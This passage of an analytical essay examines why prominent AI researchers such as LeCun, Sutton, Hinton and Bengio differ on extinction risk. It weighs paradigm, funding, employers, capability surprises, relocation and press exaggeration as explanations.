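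LeCun differs from both Hinton and Sutton on succession. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he is certain that machines will one day match humans in every domain, including science. He compares scientists' future relationship with AI to that of a professor with doctoral students who may be cleverer than the professor, and adds, "we will still be their boss." He acknowledges that the comparison is flawed, because professors want their students to become independent.

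### Faith in the current method

LeCun and Sutton come from different paradigms and disagree about succession, but both stayed calm about ChatGPT because each had spent decades on another route to intelligence and thought language models lacked something essential. LeCun had long argued for training networks to predict missing parts of their data, which is how language models learn. But he had expected the method to succeed first with video, and he told Manyika he was surprised that it worked so well for text.

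Field asked 111 respondents, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the respondents, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a label such as "deep learning" is too broad to predict how alarmed someone is about AI, and that confidence in existing methods might predict it better.

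### Does money come first?

Canadian grants gave researchers time and apparently did not influence their opinions on AI risk. Alberta supported Sutton and his less outspoken colleagues on similar terms, and CIFAR supported Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in one programme, though they later disagreed about the risk. Donors to AI safety are more likely to fund work because it favours a particular conclusion, but the timing suggests that they did not cause the most famous warnings. Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings before donors funded their safety work, and Legg wrote his thesis before DeepMind had investors.

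LeCun's record helps test whether employers shape opinions on the other side of the debate. He was already working for Facebook in 2019, so the company could have influenced him then, but his opinion of extinction risk did not change after he left. He left partly because the company drew his research group into short-term goals and discussed restricting publication, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

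Money has a stronger effect on how many people hold a view and how freely they express it. James Martin's gift created jobs for philosophers who studied catastrophe. Effective altruists have paid for courses and fellowships through which students enter AI safety. Money can also discourage discussion. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people in universities avoid discussing self-improving AI for fear of losing funding. China's state plan rewards scientists who present the danger as manageable.

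Investors also change what companies do, even when the founders' stated views stay the same. DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014 on condition that the military would not use their technology. Google has since agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, according to 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) ("As capital and politics fight over AI, who decides what it believes?"). Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, admits that fierce competition has kept AI from being developed as carefully as he planned. He still warns about the risks but has less freedom to act on his warnings.

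Microsoft and three other technology giants planned to spend US$670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than 3,000 times what Coefficient Giving has given since January 2024 to the groups it funds on transformative AI. Yet people inside the companies still talk about extinction, which suggests that funding alone does not determine opinion. The talk may persist because it does a company little harm, because it helps to win favourable rules, as LeCun suspects, or because the people who build the models believe it.

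### What changed in 2023

Changes in one person's views over time are better evidence than comparisons between cities, because the person's background stays the same. Hinton and Bengio both began warning publicly about AI risk within the same few months of 2023. Neither had moved or changed research methods, and their new funders came later. But language models had become more capable, and both men gave this as their reason.

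New abilities can't be the only reason some experts changed their views, since LeCun and Sutton saw the same models and didn't. The same evidence can change one expert's mind and not another's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two researchers each saw a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that networks would soon reach human-level intelligence. One thinks a fluent chatbot is nine times as likely to appear if networks are going to reach that level soon as if they aren't, so seeing one raises her odds to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. The other thinks fluency has little to do with intelligence and a chatbot is equally likely either way, so he stays at 10 per cent. LeCun, who said in Beijing that people are "easily fooled" by fluency, takes the second view.

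Paradigm and advances in AI capability therefore both affect how researchers see risk. New capabilities have to provide the surprise, but a researcher's background helps determine which ones are surprising. This would also explain why the typical estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts surveys hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, if most researchers were less surprised than Hinton or had less reason to think that the surprise meant danger.

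Bengio's changes of mood since then support the same conclusion, since he stayed at the same laboratory in Montreal throughout. Fortune reported that he was optimistic in January 2026 because he thought he had found a technical remedy. By September, after the summer's attacks, he was no longer optimistic.

### Researchers who moved

If cities formed opinions, people who changed cities should sometimes change their minds. The public record has few clear examples.

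Krueger and Gillian Hadfield signed warnings before and after they changed universities. Krueger's call for an indefinite moratorium goes further than those warnings, but he made it in September 2026, when many people in other cities were also making stronger demands. Sutton opened a company in Toronto, Hinton's city, without softening his views. Legg had written about the danger of superintelligence before he arrived in London.

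Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI in San Francisco, then at DeepMind in London, and then for the British government. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. Being paid by the government has not made him cautious in public. It is harder to establish whether his estimate rose or fell as he moved between these jobs.

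Song-Chun Zhu might be an exception, since he called for a national programme to build general AI after moving from Los Angeles to Beijing. But he may have had that ambition before he moved, and only found a government willing to listen once he was in Beijing.

Most of these people were established researchers with settled opinions when they moved, so the fact that their views didn't change doesn't show that a city has no effect on its students. But Hinton's own students don't all agree about the risk. Ilya Sutskever went to California, co-founded OpenAI and signed the extinction statement, while Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, who worked with Hinton at Google, play down the danger.

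### Founders, recruits and reporters

A simpler explanation is that each Canadian city has one very famous scientist, and outsiders take the scientist's opinion for the city's. Edmonton is the best example. Without Sutton, it would be known for games, prosthetic limbs and a general optimism about AI, and probably nobody would associate it with AI succession. Without Hinton, Toronto would still have Duvenaud, but not the lectures. Without Bengio, Montreal would keep Krueger and its ethics tradition but lose LawZero. The Bay Area, London and Beijing depend much less on any one person, and their positions are the hardest to sum up in a phrase.

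Famous founders can also make their city's reputation accurate by attracting people who agree with them. For example, 100 graduates might choose between Montreal and Edmonton, 20 of them worried about extinction. If the worried graduates were twice as likely to choose Montreal as Edmonton and the rest split evenly, about 25 per cent of Montreal's newcomers would be worried, against 14 per cent of Edmonton's, though neither city had changed anybody's mind. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that such sorting happens between employers, but nobody has measured it between cities.

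Access is another reason the employer probably matters more than the city. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm, according to a *Financial Times* report that Forlini cites. They work in at least two countries, for competing companies and a government, but they all have early contact with the strongest models. LeCun blames "paranoia" among effective altruists, who are numerous in such jobs, and the newspaper's evidence can't separate that cause from early access.

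Reporters then exaggerate whatever differences exist, because a scientist with an extreme view makes a better headline than a colleague who puts the risk at 5 per cent. They can also leave out the qualifications in a careful opinion. Before a debate with Bengio and Tegmark in 2023, LeCun said he would not argue that AI posed no existential risk, only that careful engineering could easily reduce it. Fortune reported in a 2026 headline that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in the article he used those words about that summer's rogue agents.
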